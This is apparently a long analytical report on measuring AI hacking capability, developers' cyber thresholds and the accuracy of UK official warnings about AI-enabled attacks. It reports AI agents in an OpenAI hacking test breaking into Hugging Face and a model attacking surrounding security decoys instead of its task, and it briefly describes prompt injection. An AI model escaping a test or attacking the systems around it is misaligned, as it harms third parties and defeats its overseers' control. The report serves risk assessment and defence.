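Rodriguez and colleagues also proposed something more ambitious, which was to estimate the cost of the same set of attacks each time a stronger model appears. Statisticians measure inflation in a similar way, by pricing the same basket of goods every month. But the results the team published for Gemini were mostly success rates, which don't measure cost. If a model solves 30% of malware challenges, an attacker still has to check its work and do the other 70%, and might save a lot of money or none.

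### What newer models have done since

Models have improved most clearly at the skill where Gemini did worst. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* reports that one of the company's coding models had scored 76% on its capture-the-flag challenges by November 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities.

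A perfect score on known vulnerabilities could partly reflect memory, because the model may have read about them in training. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also discovered two zero-days and used them in its attack. In November, OpenAI followed this with *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a specialised model for finding exploitable flaws and developing fixes.

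These tests differ from DeepMind's, so Gemini's 6% and Astra's 100% can't be compared directly. But exploit writing is a large part of building attack tools, the stage with the highest cost in the table, and it's fairly clear that a model can now do much of it.

If a model built the tools at no cost, an attack with the average cost shares in the table would become 36% cheaper, and studying the target would rise from 19% of the original cost to 30% of the remaining cost. A test that still concentrated on exploit writing would be measuring a stage that no longer limited attackers.

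### Turning test scores into estimates of harm

A score on a set of challenges is hard to turn into advice. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) pointed out that no cybersecurity benchmark connected particular scores to particular threats, such as whether a model could run a ransomware attack on its own. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that several large AI developers founded. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises companies to write detailed scenarios that specify the attacker, techniques, stages and likely damage, and then to ask where AI help would make the difference.

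SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, puts numbers on such scenarios. Its method, which Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out in general form, uses three kinds of quantity: how often somebody starts an attack, how likely the attack is to succeed, and how much harm a success does. In the simplest version, these multiply:

Expected damage per year = attempts per year × P(success) × damage per success

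*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. SaferAI divided each attack into the tactics in the ATT&CK catalogue and assumed that the attacker had to succeed at all of them. It linked the quantities in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram that shows which uncertain quantities depend on which others. Benchmark scores are inputs to the network, and experts estimate what a given score implies about an attacker's chance of succeeding at each tactic. Each estimate is a range rather than a single number. As *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* explains, the result can then be expressed as the probability that damage in a year will exceed a certain amount.

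#### A hard stage and an easy stage

An invented three-stage attack shows why it matters which stage a model improves. The attacker studies a company to pick a target machine (90% of attempts succeed), writes a working exploit for it (5%), and gets the data out before anyone notices (80%). The whole attack succeeds 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 3.6% of the time. Attackers try it 1,000 times a year, and each success costs the victim £50,000.

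One new model writes the exploit perfectly every time, and another makes the attacker's research perfect.

| | Research | Exploit | Getting data out | Whole attack | Damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 90% | 5% | 80% | 3.6% | £1.8 million |
| Model that writes exploits | 90% | 100% | 80% | 72% | £36 million |
| Model that does research | 100% | 5% | 80% | 4% | £2 million |

The exploit model makes the attack twenty times as damaging, while the research model increases the damage by about a tenth, even though it performs its own task just as perfectly.

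The research model may look unimpressive only because it had little room to improve on 90%. Suppose instead that a model adds the same ten percentage points to the exploit stage. The attacker now writes a working exploit 15% of the time, and the whole attack succeeds 10.8% of the time, three times as often as before. Averaging each model's gains over the three stages would give both models the same score.

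#### Where the estimates are weakest

The hardest number to estimate is how often a model with a given test score would help an attacker succeed in practice. Suppose a model solves 60% of exploit challenges. One expert thinks this would let the hypothetical attacker write a working exploit 10% of the time, and another says 40%. Those estimates imply £3.6 million and £14.4 million of damage a year, respectively, and the test provides no evidence for choosing between them.

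SaferAI points out that American nuclear regulators also rely on expert estimates. This precedent is only partly encouraging, because nuclear engineers have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail, while hardly anyone has observed criminals using a model released last month. Threat reports can help estimate the other inputs, such as the number of attackers and the cost of a break-in, but they are poor at measuring success rates.

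Multiplying the stages' success rates can also give the wrong answer. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at any stage 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate across all attackers is 50% at each stage, so multiplying across three stages gives 12.5%. The true figure is 36.5%, because nearly all the attackers who reach the later stages are skilled. The experts therefore have to estimate the chance of passing each stage *given that* the attacker has passed the earlier ones. SaferAI presents its assumptions as a starting point that later versions can relax.

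A simpler risk model can be easier to challenge. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, published by the research organisation GovAI in July 2026, concerns malware that spreads from machine to machine by itself. It identifies one main bottleneck, developing "elite exploits" that target widely used software, give the attacker extensive control and work without anyone clicking on anything. Using past worms and a small survey of security experts and skilled forecasters, the paper concludes that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to write such exploits, the additional damage could plausibly run to billions of dollars a year.

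If there is one clear bottleneck, people can check new test results against it. Astra's attack on a hardened browser worked when the browser opened a web file, so an attacker would normally have to persuade someone to open it. Its attack on an operating system started from an ordinary user's account. Both results are impressive, but neither is an elite exploit in GovAI's sense. Astra might be able to write one, but these results don't show that it can.

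### How developers define cyber thresholds

AI developers publish frameworks that commit them to stronger precautions once a model reaches a certain level of ability, called a *capability threshold*. OpenAI has two thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High as the level at which a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical as the level at which it could open up new ones. In practice, OpenAI takes High to mean that a model can write working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with complex and stealthy intrusions.

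Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches Critical if it can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. The framework says OpenAI won't deploy a High model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. For a Critical model, it requires such safeguards during development as well.

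Google DeepMind's threshold for cyber uplift was once much closer to the cost analysis described above. When Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, a model met the threshold if it could cut the overall cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more.

That standard is demanding. With the average shares in the table, a model that did the four most expensive stages for free would cut the total cost by about 83%, and it would have to take over a fifth stage as well to reach 90%. A model could therefore remove one bottleneck, as in the invented example, and multiply the number of successful attacks while cutting costs by far less than tenfold. This is possible because a stage can be cheap to attempt but very likely to fail, and the example measures the probability of success while the threshold measures cost.

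In September 2025 Google DeepMind replaced the tenfold figure with a broader standard based on whether a model gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The April 2026 version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), keeps the idea of a level at which a model could pose severe risks without further precautions. It also adds "tracked capability levels" in certain domains (Google DeepMind, 2025, page updated April 2026). An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the addition but criticised the framework for relying on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability.

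Anthropic's 2025 policy listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate but set no formal threshold for them. The company has since rewritten the policy and lists four versions between February and May 2026. A fifth, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. Much of it covers *risk reports*, including rules for outside review. Because frameworks change this quickly, saying that a model is "below the threshold" means little unless the policy version is given.

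### Do observed attacks count as evidence?

OpenAI's decision about Astra is the best documented case of a developer finding that a model had crossed its highest cyber threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level, based on a few days of internal tests and on experts' assessments (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, citing benchmarks and the experts' attacks on a browser and an operating system. It released the model two days later (*Safety overview*, 2026). None of these statements cited a threat report or an attacker's use of a model as evidence for the rating.

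The next release followed the same pattern. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanies the models, on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card's finding that Astra and Sol both met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The card lists the evaluations behind that finding under the models' capabilities and covers threat modelling, the study of who might misuse a model and how, separately, alongside the safeguards.

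This division of labour makes sense. OpenAI's definition of Critical doesn't mention attackers, so a model could meet it even if there were no criminals to misuse it. The company also has to apply safeguards while it is still developing a Critical model, so a threshold that depended on observed misuse would trigger them after they were most needed.

Google's standard of additional severe harm, by contrast, requires an estimate of how much harm a model would add, which depends on how many attackers there are, what they can already do and what stops them. Threat intelligence can provide some of this information, which tests of the model can't.

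In July, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) treats this incident and the evidence about Astra as separate developments. OpenAI named Astra, which had no part in the incident, as its first Critical model, so the break-in had not led the company to give that rating to whichever model was responsible. That decision is defensible, since one intrusion falls well short of "many hardened real-world critical systems".

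After the incident, OpenAI also paused some training, isolated its research systems more strictly from the internet, expanded its monitoring and said it would revise its framework. It then built a test based on the incident. Researchers added decoys to ExploitGym's hardest tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, targeted the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is the fastest case in the public record of a real intrusion leading to a test, though the test measures what a model is inclined to do rather than what it is able to do.

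Observed misuse should still be able to raise a rating. If a company rates a model below Critical based on its tests, then finds in its logs a month after release that the model broke into several well-defended banks after a customer typed one sentence, the company should say that its tests were wrong. But finding no such misuse for a year would be a poor reason to lower a rating.

### Do tests built from past attacks miss new ones?

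The obvious weakness of DeepMind's method is that every step relies on past evidence. The misuse records show what people asked of the models of the time, and attackers stop asking for things a model can't do. The 13 case studies are famous attacks that succeeded between 2010 and 2023. The experts estimated how hard each stage is for a human, but different things may be hard for a model. For example, a model can read a million lines of code in an afternoon, which would take a person far longer.

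A test can also leave out whole types of attack. None of the seven attack chains covers *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email so that someone else's AI assistant follows them. This was a minor problem when few companies let assistants read their email, but it is growing as more companies do. A model could be very good at prompt injection without scoring any higher on the 50 challenges.

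Rodriguez and colleagues intend to update the basket as attackers change, and they chose attack types partly for how much AI might help with them. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because somebody has to notice and investigate a new method before it can enter the basket, and then somebody else has to build the challenge.

Ranges with no planted flaws address this objection better. A designer who plants a flaw has already decided what the attack will be. AISI planted none in Zero Energy, so any route to the objective counted, and the models used one through the misconfigured router that AISI hadn't foreseen.

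The reply only partly succeeds. AISI's designers built the defences by thinking about likely attacks, so past attacks still shaped the network. AISI also fixed the objective in advance, so a model that invented a new way to steal from a company without obtaining the administrator's password would have failed.

Failure is also harder to interpret when a test has no planted route. If no model had solved Zero Energy, the models might have been too weak, or there might have been no way in. When designers plant a flaw, they know a solution exists and can see at which stage the model got stuck, which would help a defender decide where to spend money. A sensible testing programme would use both kinds of test.

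Tests on real software can combine some of the advantages of each. OpenAI built its V8 test entirely from flaws that people had already found, so every task had a known solution. But V8 is a real product that also has undiscovered flaws, and Astra found two of them while working on the known ones.

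## What official warnings rested on and how their forecasts held up

British officials issued five main public warnings about AI and hacking between January 2024 and December 2026, one of them jointly with allies. Intelligence analysts wrote the first two and published almost none of their evidence. The three from 2026 depended much more on how good the models had become, and officials named the tests they relied on in two of them.

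| Date | Who gave the warning | A central forecast | Published basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | NCSC | AI will almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years | Secret and public sources, none identified |
| May 2025 | NCSC | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks are unlikely to 2027 | Secret and public sources, none identified |
| April 2026 | Two British ministers | Businesses should prepare for models' abilities to increase rapidly within a year | AISI's test of Mythos Preview and its estimate of the trend |
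| June 2026 | Five Eyes agencies | AI will transform attack and defence within months | The pace of AI development |
| December 2026 | NCSC | Open-weight models will likely reach similar hacking ability during 2027 | AISI's Zero Energy test and its estimate of the lag |

### January 2024

The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* expected AI to help attackers mainly with studying targets, tricking people and picking out the valuable parts of stolen data. It considered more advanced uses unlikely before 2025, because few attackers had the necessary expertise, money and good training data. It also assumed no significant breakthrough in AI during the period, and warned that one could change the outlook for malware and zero-days. It stated that attackers of every kind were already using AI, but described no cases.

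The judgement about advanced uses held up well. A month later, OpenAI and Microsoft reported that AI had given only incremental help to the state-linked groups they had caught. Google was still describing productivity gains in January 2025.

The analysts also predicted uplift directly, which is rare in a public forecast. They published a table of how much AI would help three kinds of attacker with five activities. They expected novices, for example, to get "significant uplift (from low base)" in phishing and related tricks, and none in moving through a victim's network. Nobody can score these predictions, because the table's categories have no numbers attached (and in the key, plain "uplift" ranks above "moderate uplift"), and no one has measured what most of these attackers could do without AI.

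The table doesn't quite match the text either. It rates the uplift in making malware and exploits as moderate for novices and only minimal for organised criminals. A few paragraphs later, the analysts wrote that it was highly likely that any limited uplift in this area would go only to attackers who were already capable. In 2024, police arrested a Japanese man with no IT background for writing ransomware with chatbots, a case that fits the table better than the text.

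The analysts suggested that if attackers had learned to use AI effectively, attacks would become more numerous, more complex and more damaging. The NCSC's count of nationally significant incidents then rose from 89 to 204 and fell back to 80. If that count tracked attackers' skill with AI, they would have learned to use it effectively in 2025 and lost the ability by the summer of 2026, which is implausible.

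### May 2025

In 2024 the NCSC's analysts expected AI to help most with deceiving people. Sixteen months later, they judged it highly likely that the most significant development would be AI that helps attackers find and exploit software flaws. Attackers already needed only days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw, and the analysts thought AI would almost certainly shorten this further. The exploit_agent system that Google found in November 2026 is the kind of tool they expected. It automatically turned software fixes into working attacks.

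The analysts expected only highly capable states to get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations, while most other groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models. The criminals and spies who ran Artex on DeepSeek's cheap models did what the analysts expected of most groups. The forecast about states is much harder to check, because a government that had built its own hacking model would be unlikely to announce it.

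### April 2026

On 15 April 2026, eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, two ministers sent British businesses an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They wrote that AISI had found the model substantially more capable at hacking than any it had assessed before, and that the abilities of the best models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before.

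AISI's February estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, and Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* put it at roughly five. Small differences in doubling time add up over a year, because an ability that doubles every four months grows eightfold, compared with nearly sixfold at 4.7 months.

The test was good evidence for what the ministers said about the model. But they also wrote that the most serious attacks had long relied on a few highly skilled criminals, and that this was "now shifting". AISI had not measured any change among attackers, and Anthropic had released Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Kendall and Jarvis cited OpenAI's expansion of its Trusted Access for Cyber programme as a sign that the change went beyond one company. The expansion suggests that OpenAI believed something similar about its own models, but it is weaker evidence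 than a test.

Their forecast came true within eight months. By then, two models had solved a much harder cyber range than the one Mythos Preview had completed in three of its ten runs.

### June 2026

The heads of the cyber agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) gave the next warning on 22 June. They wrote that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years", citing the rapid pace of frontier AI development. Computer Weekly ran the story under the headline *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). Someone who read only the headline would have thought such attacks had not yet begun, but Anthropic had disclosed the GTG-1002 campaign seven months earlier.

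In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) thought the agencies believed that nobody could any longer restrict powerful hacking models to well-meaning users. If that belief is right, Anthropic's choice of who can use Mythos matters less, because attackers will soon be able to download a similar model.

The agencies also said that AI would fundamentally transform attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". Three months later, Martin said it was still unclear what this transformation would be. The agencies were right if they meant a rise in AI-assisted attacks, which the NCSC dated to September. But if they meant that exploitation would rise to match the record number of fixes, experts had still not seen this by early November.

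### December 2026

Peter Haigh wrote the NCSC's post of 1 December, the day AISI published its Zero Energy results. According to KBY Technologies, the agency told organisations that any analysis of their cyber risks done in 2025 or earlier was likely out of date. It also asked them to install fixes on internet-facing systems within hours.

The NCSC warned readers not to take the test results as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". But the agency thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks. The most exposed would be those that fell short of Cyber Essentials, the government's basic security certificate, or of the Cyber Assessment Framework, which the government recommends to large organisations. The NCSC expected that defenders could detect such attacks, though KBY Technologies pointed out that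 detection helps only if defenders respond in time.

### Why the basis of warnings changed

In May 2025 a minister presented the NCSC's forecast as a declassified intelligence assessment. Less than a year later, ministers were citing AISI's test results. AISI could test a new model within days, whereas evidence from real attacks would have had to wait until attackers got the model, used it and were caught. Test results are also easier to publish than intercepted messages, so outsiders can check whether officials have described them fairly.

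Tests are also an incomplete basis for a warning. AISI's runs on Zero Energy show what two models could do, but not how many criminals want to break into British companies or how soon they will have such models. The NCSC had to judge both of those itself.

The change is partly in who wrote the warnings. Intelligence analysts wrote the forecasts of 2024 and 2025, ministers signed the April letter, and the December warning was a blog post. The analysts still work from classified sources, as they did for their NCSC assessment of November 2026, and the agency based its warning about agentic frameworks that month on real incidents. So official warnings now rest on test results as well as on intelligence and incidents.

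### Counting one test twice

AISI's results, the NCSC's post about them and several press reports were all available in early December 2026, but only AISI had run the models on Zero Energy. The others repeated AISI's findings, so reading them as well was no reason to feel more certain.

Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a typical well-defended company. The reader judges that AISI's results are four times as likely if the model could do this as if it couldn't, so the chance should rise to 80%. The NCSC's post and a newspaper article should not raise it further, because both are based on the same 12 runs. Counting the post as another test with the same result would wrongly raise the chance to 94%, and counting the article the same way would raise it to 98%.

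The NCSC could still give the reader a good reason to move away from 80%. Its staff have seen many real networks after break-ins, so they can judge how Zero Energy compares with them. AISI can't learn this by running models on Zero Energy. The NCSC added a judgement of this kind when it wrote that networks below the Cyber Essentials standard were particularly exposed. If it had written instead that most British companies were much better defended than Zero Energy, the reader should have lowered their estimate, even though the test result was the same.

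AISI consulted the NCSC while building the range, so the NCSC is not a fully independent judge of the test. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* also introduces a post that the two bodies wrote together about how defenders can use AI.

OpenAI's rating of its models, by contrast, rests on separate measurements. Constantin reports that AISI thought its results supported OpenAI's view that both models met the Critical threshold. OpenAI had reached that view about GPT-6 Astra from its own benchmarks and from attacks by experts. The NCSC also has some evidence of its own, which comes from using models on real systems rather than on a cyber range. Expert Insights quotes Paul Chichester of the NCSC as saying that the government was using frontier models to find vulnerabilities that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find.

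Double counting is easiest to miss when a writer stops naming the original source. In its guidance on frontier AI, NCSC New Zealand wrote that "Anthropic says" Mythos Preview can find zero-days and turn them into working exploits. In the next paragraph, it wrote without attribution that Mythos has already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. That figure presumably also came from Anthropic, but a reader who later saw it quoted from a government website could easily mistake it for the government's own finding.

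### When open-weight models might catch up

The NCSC's most specific forecast in December was that open-weight models would likely reach comparable hacking ability during 2027. The NCSC based this on AISI's test and an estimate that open-weight models trail the best ones by four to six months.

According to its published method, AISI measured the lag by running open-weight models on its own hacking tasks and looking for the older leading model that each one matched. A recent open-weight model roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on short tasks, but only Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on the cyber ranges. AISI put the lag at four to seven months, and the longer figure evidently comes from the ranges. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

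OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Adding the lag to those dates gives a rough idea of when an equally capable open-weight model might appear.

| Lag | Equal to GPT-6 Astra | Equal to GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | January 2027 | March 2027 |
| 6 months | March 2027 | May 2027 |
| 7 months | April 2027 | June 2027 |
| 10 months | July 2027 | September 2027 |

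All the dates fall in 2027, so the forecast doesn't depend on which of AISI's figures is right. The lag behind GPT-6 Astra would have to reach nearly 16 months for 2027 to end without a model that matches it.

That could still happen. AISI measured the lag against models that completed far less of its ranges than the Astra models do, and a sudden jump at the frontier may take longer to copy than steady progress. Developers of open-weight models may also decide to limit their models' hacking ability, as Moonshot did when it removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi's training. "Likely" means 55–75% on the probability yardstick, a range that seems about right or perhaps a little low.

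### Were fully automated attacks "unlikely"?

In May 2025 the NCSC's analysts judged that the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks was "unlikely to 2027" and that skilled people would need to remain involved. The forecast appeared to hold for at least the first six months. The GTG-1002 operators had to approve the main steps, and Anthropic thought that Claude's tendency to make things up was an obstacle to full autonomy. *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a memo from the American law firm Paul, Weiss, repeated this view to companies.

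In 2026 it became much harder to say whether the forecast was still right.

| Case | Reason to count it | Reason not to |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, September 2025 | A model did most of the work against real organisations | People approved the main steps |
| Sysdig's ransomware case, July 2026 | Cisco called it fully autonomous | It may not have been advanced |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | An AI agent carried out the whole incident | It escaped from a company's test, and no attacker sent it |
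| exploit_agent, November 2026 | Google said that no human was in the loop | A person set it up, and it used flaws that already had fixes |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | Two models took over a hardened network unaided | AISI owned the network, and nobody was defending it |

The analysts' glossary defines "AI design" and "vulnerability", but not "advanced" or "fully automated". If "fully automated" means that nobody intervenes once the attack has started, exploit_agent qualifies. If it also means that nobody chose the targets or built the system, none of the deliberate attacks in the table qualifies, and perhaps none ever will, because a deliberate attack requires someone to intend it.

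"Advanced" could describe the technique, the target or the attacker. An attack that uses a zero-day is advanced in technique even if the victim is a small shop. One that gets through a bank's defences with a stolen password has a difficult target but uses a simple technique. People also often call any attack by a state's hackers advanced, which would include GTG-1002 even though it relied mostly on standard tools.

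Even "development" is ambiguous. If it covers showing in a laboratory that such an attack is possible, AISI's test probably settles the matter, and the unlikely thing happened. If the analysts meant that real attackers would have the ability and use it on well-defended victims, there was no clear public case by early December 2026. (It is also unclear whether "to 2027" ends on the first day of that year or the last.)

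The NCSC writes about threats, so its forecast was most likely about real attackers, and in that case it had not been proved wrong. The explanation behind the forecast has held up less well. The analysts expected advanced attacks to keep requiring skilled people, but the models needed none on Zero Energy.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score, a common measure of a forecast's accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability the forecast gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

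"Unlikely" covers 25–35%, with a midpoint of 30%. The score is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if fully automated advanced attacks arrive in time and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if they don't. The table gives the scores for the midpoints of several ranges on the yardstick.

| Phrase | Middle of range | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Realistic possibility | 45% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
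| Likely | 65% | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Highly likely | 85% | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Almost certain | 97.5% | 0.001 | 0.95 |

Forecasters get the best average score by giving their real opinion. Suppose an analyst forecasts many events that each have a 30% chance of happening. If the analyst says 30% every time, the average score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If the analyst says 10% to sound more decisive, the average is 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25, which is no better than saying 50% about everything.

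Forecasters can get a good average score by mostly predicting the obvious. If nine "almost certain" judgements come true and one "unlikely" event also happens, the average is about 0.05, which looks very good. Much of what the NCSC called almost certain in 2025 was hard to get wrong. A fairer test would compare the analysts' scores with those of other people who answered the same questions.

Retelling a forecast can also change its score. The NCSC judged that AI tools would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities by 2027, but Tech Monitor reported this as "likely". If the forecast comes true, the original scores 0.001 and the retelling 0.12. The minister who launched the forecast said that AI "is going to" make attacks more frequent and more intense. Taken literally, that is a probability of 100%, which scores a perfect 0 if he was right and 1 if he was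 wrong.

To score the forecast about automated attacks, someone must first decide whether the event happened, and judges who agree on the facts may still disagree about what the analysts' wording meant. A judge who counts Zero Energy as the development of an advanced attack would give the NCSC a score of 0.49. A stricter judge would give it 0.09 if the year ends without a case that meets their standard.

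### Did AI create new methods?

In May 2025, the analysts also judged it highly likely that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions between then and 2027 by improving existing methods "rather than creating novel threat vectors". They had written something similar in 2024 but gave no probability.

Most of the evidence supports these forecasts. The NCSC's incident team had seen no new class of attack by the end of August 2026. According to Martin, Horne said in November that he expected more incidents, but "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". The zero-day that Google thought criminals had developed with AI relied on a new flaw, but its purpose was to get around login checks, which attackers have long tried to do.

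Malware that calls a language model while it runs is harder to classify as old or new. PROMPTSTEAL stole documents, which spies have done for decades, but it had a language model write the commands during the attack. It counts as a new method if attacks are classified by how the software works, but not if they are classified by what they achieve.

The same assessment also described a new kind of attack. The analysts wrote that companies were connecting AI systems to their data and equipment, and that attackers would almost certainly exploit this "additional threat vector", for example through prompt injection. They probably meant that companies would create this opening by installing AI systems, while attackers' own use of AI would mostly improve old methods. The distinction is reasonable, but readers have to work it out themselves to reconcile this warning with the analysts' prediction that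 there would be no new threat vector.

The forecast also combines three claims, that the volume of intrusions would rise, that their impact would rise, and that both would happen through existing methods. If the claims were independent, each would need a probability of about 95% for all three to have an 85% chance of being right. The evidence for the claim about existing methods is good, and the volume of attacks probably rose in the second half of 2026. The claim about impact is doubtful, because the NCSC counted far fewer nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2026 than in the year before. The analysts could reply that there would have been even fewer without AI. That may be true, but it would make the forecast a claim about uplift, which nobody can check from the totals.

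On balance, this forecast has held up well. But much of the evidence that attackers are doing nothing new comes from the NCSC itself, so of all its forecasts, this is the one it could most easily judge in its own favour. Investigators also find it easiest to recognise methods they already know, so a really new one might be recorded for months as an unexplained break-in.

### Wording a forecast so that it can be scored

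Some official forecasts are too vague to score. In November 2026 Horne warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. "Real prospect" is not on the yardstick, "the coming months" has no end date, and Horne didn't say which count of incidents would have to set a record. The ICO's count had already set a record in the three months to September.

The NCSC was similarly vague when it called it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into "a proportion" of British networks, since even one network in 100,000 would count. In June 2026, according to RUSI, the agency judged that by 2028 attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology "at scale" across critical infrastructure. A water company might call ten cases "at scale", while a security firm might expect more than a thousand.

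The NCSC could have worded its forecast about automated attacks more like this:

> There is a 30% chance that the NCSC will confirm by 31 December 2027 that an AI system, acting on a single instruction from a person, broke into an organisation without its permission and took over its main administrator account. To count, the organisation must have had a current Cyber Essentials certificate.

The wording now uses a well-defended target as the criterion for "advanced" and a single instruction as the criterion for "fully automated". AISI's test would not count, because AISI authorized the attack on its own network. Another accident like the one at Hugging Face might count, because the wording doesn't require a criminal. To exclude accidents, the analysts would have to say so explicitly.

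For "at scale", the analysts could give a probability for each of several numbers. They might put the chance of at least five confirmed cases in 2028 at 90%, of at least 25 at 65% and of at least 100 at 20%. Readers would then learn how many cases the analysts expected and how sure they were.

A precise forecast could be technically correct but leave readers prepared for the wrong thing, because attackers might do something worse that its wording doesn't cover. Publishing a few narrow forecasts next to each broad judgement would reduce this risk. Some of the evidence needed to judge the forecasts would be secret, but the NCSC could publish only whether each one came true and let a few outsiders with security clearance check the result.

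A good warning can also prevent the thing it predicts. If companies follow the NCSC's advice and take their old systems off the internet, attackers may never exploit them at scale, and the forecast will look wrong because the advice worked. This is much less of a problem for forecasts about what models can do, because installing fixes doesn't make a model weaker. The forecast about open-weight models is the easiest to score. The NCSC would only have to define "comparable" as, say, solving Zero Energy in at least half of twelve runs, and AISI could download the best open-weight models at the end of 2027 and test them.
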